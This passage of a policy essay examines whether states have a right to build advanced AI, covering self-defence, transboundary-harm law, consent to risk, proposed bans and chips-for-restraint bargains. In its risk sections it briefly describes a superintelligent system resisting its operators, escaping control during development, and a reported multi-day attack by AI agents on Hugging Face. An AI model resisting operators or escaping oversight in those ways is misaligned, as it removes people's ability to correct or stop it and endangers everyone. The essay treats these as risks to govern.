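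Huemer's story is a good argument against interfering with states, but it does not support a claim to American processors. If a foreign power sabotages a country's air-defence software on the eve of an invasion, it acts much like the accomplice, and the country can fairly complain of more than the damage to its software. But the accomplice took a gun that the victim already had. A neighbour who declines to sell his own gun has not done the same thing, even if he ought to have been more helpful.

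Hugh LaFollette is more sceptical. In "Gun Control" (2000) he treats any right to own a gun as derived from more basic interests that guns serve, such as staying alive. Whether people have a right to a given kind of gun then depends on how well it protects its owners and how much danger it creates for everyone else. LaFollette proposes strict liability and compulsory insurance for gun owners rather than a ban on all guns. Under strict liability, owners would have to pay for harm done with their guns even if they were not at fault.

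Governments accepted a similar rule for space in 1972, under which a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground. They could do the same for AI. The rule would be sensible for a model that disrupts a neighbour's banks, but it would be of little use for a disaster that no government could pay for.

In "Why Gun 'Control' Is Not Enough" (*New York Times*, 2012), Jeff McMahan disputes the comparison between a gun ban and the theft of a gun. Unlike a thief, an effective ban disarms most attackers as well as the victim, so people are less likely to need a gun. McMahan compares gun owners to nuclear powers. The first state to get nuclear weapons becomes safer and makes others less safe, so the others want them too. If all of them succeed, each is in more danger than if none had tried. A right to self-defence is then a poor reason to oppose a ban, since the ban may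 protect people better than having weapons would.

But McMahan's unarmed citizens can call the police, and states cannot. A country that gives up a weapon while its enemies keep theirs can rely only on its allies, if it has any. This difference makes the self-defence argument stronger for states than for gun owners when a state would have to give up AI unilaterally. The difference matters much less if rivals give up the same systems and inspectors can verify this.

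The gun debate also indicates that, to complete the argument, a government would have to prove more than that advanced AI would be useful in a war. To establish that it needs advanced AI, it would have to show that it would still be safer with its own system after its rivals had reacted, and that neither a less capable model nor an ally's system would protect it well enough. To establish that it wrongs nobody, it would have to show that it could develop and keep the system without seriously endangering people who have not attacked it.

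### Rodin's doubt about national self-defence

The comparison with gun owners holds only if states have a right of self-defence like a person's. In *War and Self-Defense* (2002), David Rodin argues that they don't. A person may kill an attacker because the attacker threatens something of the greatest value, usually the person's life. Rodin asks what a state could lose to an aggressor that would be valuable enough to justify killing, and considers two answers.

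One view is that national defence is simply many people defending their own lives together. Rodin objects that an aggressor may not want to kill anyone. Suppose an army crosses a border to seize a province and will shoot only if somebody resists. International law lets the invaded state fight back, although nobody's life is in danger until it does. A right that belonged only to individuals whose lives were under threat would not cover this case.

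The other answer is that a state has something like a life of its own, in the shared institutions and culture of its people. Rodin doubts that this common life is valuable enough to justify killing to defend it, especially since some states oppress the people whose common life they supposedly protect. He thinks war against an aggressor might instead be justified as law enforcement, but only if a universal state with proper authority waged it.

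I think the bloodless invasion example is less damaging than Rodin believes. A mugger who will stab his victims only if they refuse to hand over their money still threatens their lives, and most people think a victim may refuse and then fight back. Citizens who refuse to surrender their political freedom to an invading army are in a similar position. This reply works best when a state's citizens have such freedom to lose, or when its enemies plan to kill them.

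Rodin's argument does not undermine Article 51, because a legal right can exist without the moral foundation that people usually give it. But the argument does make it harder to infer a moral right to AI from the legal right to self-defence. If national defence matters because it protects people, then a government must show that its AI would protect people, not just that it governs a state. A dictatorship that would mainly use advanced AI to watch its own citizens has a much weaker moral claim than a democracy under bombardment, even though Article 51 applies equally to both.

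### What states told the United Nations

Several governments have asserted parts of the self-defence argument in talks on military AI. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. His report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), reproduces the replies of 31 states. The Assembly had asked them to focus on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons.

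Ukraine comes closest to the full argument. It wrote that it develops and uses military AI exclusively to strengthen its defences, "by exercising the right to self-defence provided by the Charter". It thus treated both development and use as part of self-defence. Ukraine was fighting off an invasion at the time, so it could point to an actual attack and an immediate need for these systems. It did not claim that countries at peace have the same right. It also warned of a new arms race and noted that there is no multilateral framework to control the spread of weapons with integrated AI.

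India cited the right to self-defence as a standard for using military AI, saying that states should use it lawfully and in accordance with that right. Separately, it said that rules should apply to applications and uses, not to the technology or its components, and that nobody should restrict access to technologies for development. It did not derive this access from self-defence.

Egypt asserted a right to the technology when it asked for a balance between stopping AI from spreading to non-state groups and "maintaining the rights of States to acquire AI and dual-use technologies". It also opposed discriminatory export controls. Egypt did not say where these rights come from. It called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that function without human control, so it evidently did not think a right to acquire AI covers every weapon a state could build with it.

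These submissions are good evidence that governments consider military AI a legitimate part of national defence. They are weaker evidence that international law gives every state a right to it, because each country described its own policy and most avoided the word "right" when discussing possession. The General Assembly has since decided to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

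### Defensive tools, military AI and superintelligence

The self-defence argument is strongest for tools that mainly protect, such as software that detects intrusions into a power grid or helps shoot down incoming drones. A state under attack needs such tools, and they usually pose little danger to anyone who doesn't attack it. In its submission to the United Nations, Argentina called AI a legitimate tool of national defence, particularly in its non-lethal uses, and asked governments to avoid premature rules that would limit "legitimate defensive technologies". A treaty that stopped a country from protecting its hospitals against hackers would be hard to justify to that country.

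Even here the argument may not support a right to *advanced* AI. Austria described cybersecurity as a race between offensive and defensive models, in which an old model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer one will find. Defenders therefore have a strong reason to want the best models, but they could use somebody else's. They need to build their own only if suppliers are unreliable, as they were for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, and no ally will provide a model instead. Defence is also hard to separate from attack, since a hacker could exploit the same flaw that a model finds for engineers to repair.

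Military AI includes systems that choose targets, plan offensives and advise commanders. States may use force in self-defence, so they have a reasonable claim to the ordinary means of using it, and AI is becoming one of them. The claim has conditions. Austria pointed out that the parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. China wrote that countries developing "legitimate national defence capabilities" should not seek absolute military superiority through AI. This follows from the self-defence argument, whatever one thinks of China's own conduct. If self-defence justifies a country's weapons, it justifies its rival's too, and they cannot both have a right to be ahead. Each has a right to at most what it needs to defend itself, although they will often disagree about how much that is.

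The argument is weakest for superintelligence. Necessity and proportionality require a state to keep its force within limits, and Switzerland told the United Nations that states may use military AI only if they can reasonably foresee its effects. A government that cannot control a superintelligent system can neither limit the force the system uses nor foresee its effects. It also cannot rely on the system for defence. Because such a system might escape during development, the government could not promise to build it and hold it in reserve, as it could with a nuclear warhead.

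A government might reply that a hostile power is about to build superintelligence, and that only a superintelligence of its own could save it. This is Fleischhauer's argument about the last available means again, and it would be powerful if the system were controllable and there were no alternative. But the need arises only because a rival is building one, so an agreement that stopped both would remove it. If the rival refused to agree, or cheated, the government would still need to explain why its people would be any safer with its own uncontrollable system than with the rival's. If it had learned to control the system, it would have a better case for building it, but its neighbours would then have reason to fear the absolute superiority that self-defence does not justify.

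## The case that no state may build AI that endangers everyone

Some people argue that every state has a duty not to build superintelligence, because a system that escaped its developers' control could kill people in countries that had no say in building it. Some base this duty on existing international law, while others base it on ordinary morality and want governments to write it into a treaty.

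In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe a danger from advanced AI that does not depend on anyone's malice. Their account comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, and if it controls more resources. A highly capable system might therefore resist its operators and harm people who got in its way, even if its developers had given it a goal that looked harmless. Governments can correct some of their mistakes about a slow danger such as climate change, but they may get only one attempt at keeping control of a system that can outsmart them.

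### The duty to prevent harm

The legal argument begins with a 1941 ruling about a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter had drifted across the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State, and Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal. The tribunal held that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" in such a way that fumes injure another state's territory, or people and property there. It limited this rule to cases of serious consequence in which clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

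Canada was answerable for the smelter even though a private company ran it, so a government cannot escape the duty by pointing out that a company trained the model. The need for clear and convincing evidence is a bigger problem for opponents of superintelligence, because the tribunal had damaged trees to consider and nobody can produce such evidence of an extinction that has not happened.

Later versions of the duty cover risk as well as injury. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. The same sentence recognises each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, so a government that appeals to the right has to accept the duty too. The declaration is not binding, but the International Court of Justice called the duty part of international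 law in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, worked out what the duty involves. Its articles on preventing transboundary harm cover lawful activities that carry a risk, and they expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. This describes superintelligence well, if the campaigners are right about it. A state that hosts such an activity must:

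- make the activity subject to prior authorisation;
- assess the harm it could do abroad;
- notify the states likely to suffer that harm;
- consult them about preventive measures.

If the consultation fails, the host state may still go ahead, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. The articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, a limit the Commission set to exclude such things as the effects of monetary policy. It is unclear how far they cover harm caused by software. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, though lawyers use them as a guide to customary international law.

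The International Court of Justice gave the strongest statement of the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court held unanimously that customary law obliges states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard of care is stringent. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels. By analogy, a government that licensed or subsidised a superintelligence project without adequate safeguards would also be in breach. But the Court could rely on decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved, and nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. The opinion also concerns the environment, so a lawyer would need the older, more general forms of the duty to cover, for example, an attack on foreign hospitals.

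Legal writers on AI are cautious. According to an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let developers build AI agents on their territory, and to try to prevent harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign states.

Even without the "arguably", this is a duty of care, not a ban. The Trail tribunal let the smelter stay open but told the company how to run it. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to properly inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising a pulp mill on their shared river, but the court let the mill keep operating.

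To derive a ban from a duty of care, campaigners also have to argue that no amount of care would be enough. A state owes more care when the danger is greater. If the danger is everyone's death, and nobody knows how to control the system, the only adequate precaution may be not to build it. The conclusion follows, but some developers reject the premise about control, which is a technical claim, and the ban would lapse if somebody found a reliable method.

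### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues try to show that uncertainty does not excuse governments from acting. They rely on the precautionary principle, whose best-known form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

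1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk.
2. AI may cause human extinction, though scientists do not agree on the probability.
3. Under human rights law, states must actively protect life, including against grave threats that are uncertain.
4. So states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI in order to reduce the risk of extinction.

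Even the most active regulators have fallen short of this standard. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to shut down certain systems, and the Council of Europe has adopted the first binding treaty on AI, but Druzin and colleagues object that neither addresses extinction.

The first step is the weakest in law. The International Court of Justice treats precaution as part of the care that states owe the climate, but it has not declared a general rule covering every technology. The third step has better support. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. It extended this duty to people abroad whose lives are directly and foreseeably affected by activities on a state's territory. But the Committee's comments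 do not bind states, the United States rejects such a broad reading of its duties to foreigners, and China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The argument is therefore hardest to use against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

If the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, not a duty to prohibit. Four days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that such warnings from the companies' own leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Their case would also establish only a duty to regulate. Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, similarly uses the duty to prevent harm and the protection of life to support coordinated emergency planning before a crisis.

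Precaution also requires some minimum of evidence. Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree that the risk is not zero, but that is too low a bar, because almost everything has some chance of leading to disaster. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea suggested a better test in 2011, when it required "plausible indications" of a risk.

Expert opinion is some evidence that advanced AI could endanger everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI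 has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. These figures are judgements, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Many of the experts have also been persuaded by the same few arguments.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects those arguments altogether. Its main objections are that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people, that self-improvement levels off as nearly every real process does, and that machines do not develop goals of their own. The first two objections do not refute the arguments. A system could be dangerous because it was very good at hacking and persuasion, whether or not anyone could measure its intelligence. And self-improvement might level off only after the system had far surpassed its makers.

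The third objection is stronger, since no existing system has tried to exterminate anyone. But a system can do harm without that aim. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Persuasion also cites users' ability to read a chatbot's reasoning as a reassurance, but this offers little protection if nobody reads it in time. The attack is evidence that losing control of AI is a plausible risk.

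### Risk without consent

The moral argument is simpler than the legal one. Nobody asked the people of Barbados whether a company in California may train a system that could kill them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Common Dreams reports. Such a gamble is wrong partly because the people at risk have not agreed to it, and this remains wrong even if nobody is harmed.

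This cannot mean that people may never impose any risk on anyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If the answer were zero, nobody would be allowed to drive a car. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people benefit greatly from the roads on which they slightly endanger others.

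A race to superintelligence would be hard to justify as a fair exchange of risks and benefits. If the United States built AI that endangered everyone, Barbados would bear the risk without imposing a similar one on the United States, and it has no promise of a share in the gains. A developer could meet part of the objection by sharing the benefits, but Barbados would still have had no say in the decision.

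Suppose that a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, builds a system with a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth. The 1 per cent is illustrative, not an estimate. The expected number of deaths is 1 per cent of 8.2 billion, or 82 million, of which about 3.4 million are in the country itself and about 79 million are elsewhere. If the chance were one in 10,000, the total would fall to 820,000, but 96 per cent of the expected deaths would still be abroad, and a government that considered only its own citizens would leave them out.

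Expected benefits count as well as expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, and a system that cured most diseases could save more than 82 million lives before long. Someone who cares only about the total number of lives saved and lost might therefore accept the gamble. But a surgeon may not force an operation on a patient merely because the odds are good, and someone who cares about consent can still reject the gamble for the same reason.

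People with incurable diseases have not consented to a ban either. Failing to develop a cure is usually less bad than killing someone, but governments cannot get everyone's consent, whether they allow advanced AI or ban it. The most anyone can reasonably demand is consent through representatives. The American Congress can consent for Americans, but not for the other 96 per cent of the world's population.

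### The atomic proposals of 1946

The United States once offered to give up sole control of nuclear technology. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, published a report by a panel of advisers. David Lilienthal led the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. States could still do safer work, such as research and medicine, under licence.

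The advisers wanted the dangerous plants to belong to the authority because they did not trust inspection alone. If states could run such plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to guess at their intentions. If only the authority could run them, any national plant would itself be a violation, and discovering it would give other states time to react.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to present the plan, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system of control was working.

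The Soviet Union rejected the American plan. Without the veto, it expected to lose votes to the Americans and their allies, who then dominated the United Nations. It did not want a foreign authority owning mines and plants on its territory. It also objected to opening its country to outsiders while the United States still had the bomb. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, with controls to follow. The Americans thought this would disarm them without any assurance that others would comply. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Stalin already had his own bomb project, which led to a first test in 1949, and he might have refused any version of the plan.

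The failure is poor evidence that states would reject every ban on a dangerous technology, but it does show why they may reject a ban that favours one state during the transition, even if it eventually treats all states equally. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee similarly suggests that calls for restraint in AI may come partly from market leaders who want to stop latecomers from catching up.

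### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published the most detailed plan for a ban, the work by Scher and colleagues. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. The limits depend on how many floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic, a developer uses to train a model:

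- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they need no approval.

People could keep using existing AI. Better algorithms would let developers make better models with the same amount of computing, so the coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

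The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much training as the limit allows, according to Scher and colleagues. The limit would also block modest national projects. The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Swiss could keep Apertus but not train a successor on the same scale. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than too low.

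They want the agreement to cover every country because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if America and China both paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, sanctions against countries that stay out and, if necessary, disrupting those countries' AI projects.

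*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate draft that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why it denies chips to non-parties, the states that do not join. Some AI activities would be safe only under international supervision, which non-parties are not under. Article I therefore reserves these activities, and the chips that could lead to superintelligence, for parties to protect "all life on Earth". Limiting chips to parties is a safety measure as well as a reward for joining, since a superintelligence built by a non-party would be as dangerous as any other.

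A treaty cannot by itself forbid a non-party from training a model. Its parties can refuse to sell chips, and under the Lotus reasoning this wrongs nobody unless they have promised otherwise. Denying a non-party the use of chips it already has is harder to justify. The parties would need to rely on a duty that binds the non-party even without the treaty, such as the duty to prevent harm, and that duty does not clearly amount to a ban.

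The two drafts also differ on who would make decisions. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China and add other powerful states as appropriate. The treaty draft has a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and decides most questions by majority. No country would have a veto, and at least one permanent member would probably object to that, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Latecomers would also have reason to complain about either draft, because the countries with the strongest models could keep using them while nobody else could train one as strong.

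Stopping also has risks. Persuasion points out that AI that could help design a deadly virus might also help develop a universal vaccine, and that a halt could deprive humanity of defences against asteroids and runaway climate change. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution gives no guidance if it forbids every course that might end badly, because it then forbids both acting and refraining.

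The objection is weak for asteroids and stronger for pandemics. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet, about one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about one in ten from AI that is not aligned with human values. If his figures are even roughly right, waiting some decades for help with asteroids adds very little risk, but waiting for help with pandemics might add a great deal. The treaty draft would reduce this added risk by letting two-thirds of the council approve larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology. The provision is sensible, but a model good enough at biology to design vaccines may be close to what the treaty forbids.

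### Miotti's narrower ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants to prohibit much less. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he distinguishes superintelligence from AI in general, which he considers vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. He thinks the slower pace that Amodei and others have called for would only delay extinction, so he wants governments to ban superintelligence outright and leave other AI development alone.

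Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other countries one at a time, and make sure that nobody else builds it. The coalition would rely on deterrence and on the West's control of advanced chips. Miotti also uses the argument from sovereignty against building superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence could overpower any government, so a state that builds one threatens every other state's sovereignty as well as its own.

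Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills to ban the technology in both the United States and Britain. The British bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, would also require the government to champion an international ban, according to Miotti. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, also wants Britain to lead such an effort. He argues that even the leading military powers have no interest in losing control of armed forces that increasingly depend on AI. But those powers may disagree about how likely they are to lose control, and each may trust itself to avoid it.

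Governments would find Miotti's ban easier to accept than the Institute's, because they could keep improving AI for their armies and industries. But it would be harder to enforce. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and no human can control. Hardly any developer will admit to building that, and a company that expects to control its system can say the ban does not apply. Inspectors would then have to prove the company wrong before the system existed. A limit of 10^24 FLOP avoids this dispute, because inspectors can measure computation without predicting what a model will do, but it would also ban many harmless models.

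## The case for a conditional right exchanged for accepting limits

A government that believes it is free to develop advanced AI may still accept limits if other governments offer enough in return. On this view, a state that joins an agreement gives up some of its freedom and lets inspectors check its compliance in return for technology, greater security and a say in the rules. In Hohfeld's terms, it exchanges a liberty, which obliges nobody to help it, for a claim-right to benefits that the other members owe it as long as it respects the limits.

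People who think that no state may build superintelligence will reject part of this argument, because a state can't trade away a freedom it never had. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If so, a state that demands something in return for holding back is asking to be rewarded for not endangering everyone, including itself. The exchange is easier to defend when the limits also cover AI that the state could have used safely, because it then gives up something valuable.

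The model for this exchange comes from nuclear policy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. He did not propose, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report had, that states hand over their dangerous plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under its statute, a country that takes the agency's help must promise not to use it for military purposes and must admit inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency still both promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects facilities.

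### A worked bargain

Suppose that developing AI freely is worth 10 to a state and joining an agreement is worth 7. The state would lose 3 by joining, so it will join only if the other members give it something worth at least 3, such as money, chips or access to models.

Now suppose the members may lawfully deny chips to outsiders. Without them, developing AI alone is worth only 5 to the state. It gains 2 by joining, so it would join without compensation and would even pay a small fee.

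The state wants the same things in both cases, and only its legal position differs. If outsiders had a claim-right to buy chips, the members would have to compensate the state for its restraint, whereas if outsiders have only a liberty to build what they can, the state bears the loss itself. The dispute about the right is therefore partly about who bears that loss, so even a government with no plans to build a frontier model has a reason to care about it.

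The economist Ronald Coase made a similar point in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), about a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. He argued that if the two can bargain at no cost, they will settle on the same number of cattle whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage, and the law decides only who pays whom. This may not hold for AI. Suppose the members value the state's restraint at only 2. They won't pay 3 for it, so the state stays out if they have to sell it chips. If they may refuse, Coase's reasoning implies that the state should offer them between 2 and 3 for chips without limits. Governments that fear a disaster are unlikely to sell on those terms, so the law on chips may decide whether the state joins as well as who pays.

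For most states, the 10 is out of reach regardless of the law. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent, and concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier AI alone. A country in that position has little to offer by promising restraint. If it wants a share of the benefits, it has to appeal to fairness or need, or offer something else, such as minerals or electricity. China makes some of its own chips, so losing access to foreign ones would hurt it less, and the other members would have to offer it more.

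*IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper, uses a formal model to examine when a leader in a technology race can share some of its advances in return for restraint on the most dangerous ones. In the model, whether such deals are possible depends heavily on the gap between the leader and the laggard, which sometimes must be neither too small nor too large. This is plausibly because a laggard close behind may prefer to keep racing since it could win, while a leader far ahead has little to fear and so little reason to share.

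What states give up, and so what they can ask for in return, also depends on what the agreement limits. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a non-proliferation regime, a regime based on verification and an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible for AI. Non-proliferation places the heaviest demands on states that don't yet have the technology. Verification lets states keep building but requires them to admit inspectors. Under a monopoly, even the United States would have to give up its national projects, so the country that is now ahead would have the most to offer in exchange.

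### Chips for Peace and the early proposals

O'Keefe (2024) adapted Eisenhower's offer to AI in *Chips for Peace*. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that made three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to protect public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undercutting these efforts, mainly by keeping chips and data centres out of their reach. A country would thus get a share of the benefits if it regulated its developers and lose access to the hardware if it refused.

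Under jurisdictional certification, an idea from 2023, an international body would check each country's regulation of civilian AI against common standards and certify the country rather than its companies. Certified countries could trade with each other as usual. They would refuse to import goods that uncertified countries had made with the help of AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Governments handle aviation safety in a similar way. If a country's aviation regulator fails an American audit, the United States stops that country's airlines from adding routes to America.

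An import ban would affect even a country that made all its own chips, as long as it wanted to export. But the scheme leaves out military AI, where many governments would be least willing to accept limits. Its proponents hoped that civilian rules would serve as a test for military ones.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), written in September 2024, combines the two approaches. An international agency would monitor national regulation, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips.

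Governments have adopted none of these plans. The Biden administration's export rule came closest. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, it divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia that were already barred from buying the chips, and a large group in between. Countries in the middle group could raise the cap on their purchases by accepting American security conditions. The rule exchanged chips for restraint, but the US government set the terms alone. It rescinded the rule two days before companies were due to comply.

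Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* is pessimistic about building such institutions in advance. He argues that the AI summits failed to produce them, that disagreements between the United States, Russia and Europe have paralysed the G7, and that Washington hardly treats cooperation between national AI safety institutes as a basis for serious agreements. Governments have nevertheless kept joining Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Israel and Qatar both joined within 48 hours in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But Pax Silica lacks the safety regulation that O'Keefe made a condition of entry.

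### Benefit-sharing and Martin and Kelly's model

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, which Claire Dennis and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2025, distinguishes sharing the resources for building AI, such as computing power, from sharing access to finished systems or the money made from them. If Barbados accepted limits in exchange for a share of the profits, it could spend the money on anything, but the value of access to a model would depend on the supplier keeping its promise to run it.

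The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advised the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. This would reduce the 10 in the worked example, because a country that can buy good applications gains less from building a model. CNAS also suggested safeguards on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to ensure that neither country overtakes the United States in computing power. These terms give a buyer technology but not the vote on the rules that the exchange view also promises.

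*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would allow developers to exceed a set amount of computing only under rigorous oversight, with audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This proposal comes closest to a literal conditional right, because developers could keep building powerful systems as long as they passed the audits.

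The benefit states receive for accepting limits could also be the frontier system itself. An essay in Lawfare proposes that the United States and China jointly run the world's best AI laboratory, so that both obtain transformative AI at the same time and neither gains power over the other. The plan gives the two rivals a reason to stop racing, but no other state would have a reason to accept limits.

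In November 2026 the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part model for the United States and China. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

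In this kind of bargain, each side holds back in a way the other can check, in return for the other doing the same. If one cheats, the obvious sanction is that the other may resume. Neither government has to pay the other or recognise its right to build, which avoids the dispute about who pays. But each must believe that it would be better off if both held back than if it raced and won. *MAD problem* quotes America's treasury secretary as saying, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". However good the audits are, a government that sincerely believes this will see an agreement to hold back as losing slowly.

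### Whether a state under threat of exclusion consents

A state that joins because it would otherwise lose its chips has not had much choice, but this usually does not make the treaty invalid. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Developing countries wanted the convention to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

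The International Court of Justice has also been slow to find coercion. In 1961 Iceland and Britain agreed that disputes over fishing limits could go to the Court. When Iceland tried to escape the agreement in the early 1970s, it pointed out that the Royal Navy had been using force in Icelandic waters before the two countries agreed. The Court accepted that a treaty obtained by force is void, but held in 1973 that Iceland had negotiated freely. A country that signed an AI treaty to get chips would have a much weaker complaint than Iceland's, though it would have a better one if the treaty's members had threatened to bomb its data centres.

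The moral question is harder. In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave people worse off than they have a right to be. Suppose a landowner tells the villagers to vote for him or stop using his well. He is threatening them if they have a right to the water, but otherwise he is offering it on an unpleasant condition.

Whether the exchange is coercive under Wertheimer's test depends on the original dispute over what right states have to AI. If states have a claim-right to buy chips, "join or go without" is a threat to take something from them, and their consent is worth little. If they have only a liberty to build AI, the same offer is a hard bargain. Defenders of the exchange therefore can't just point out that every member signed, because they first have to say what outsiders were entitled to.

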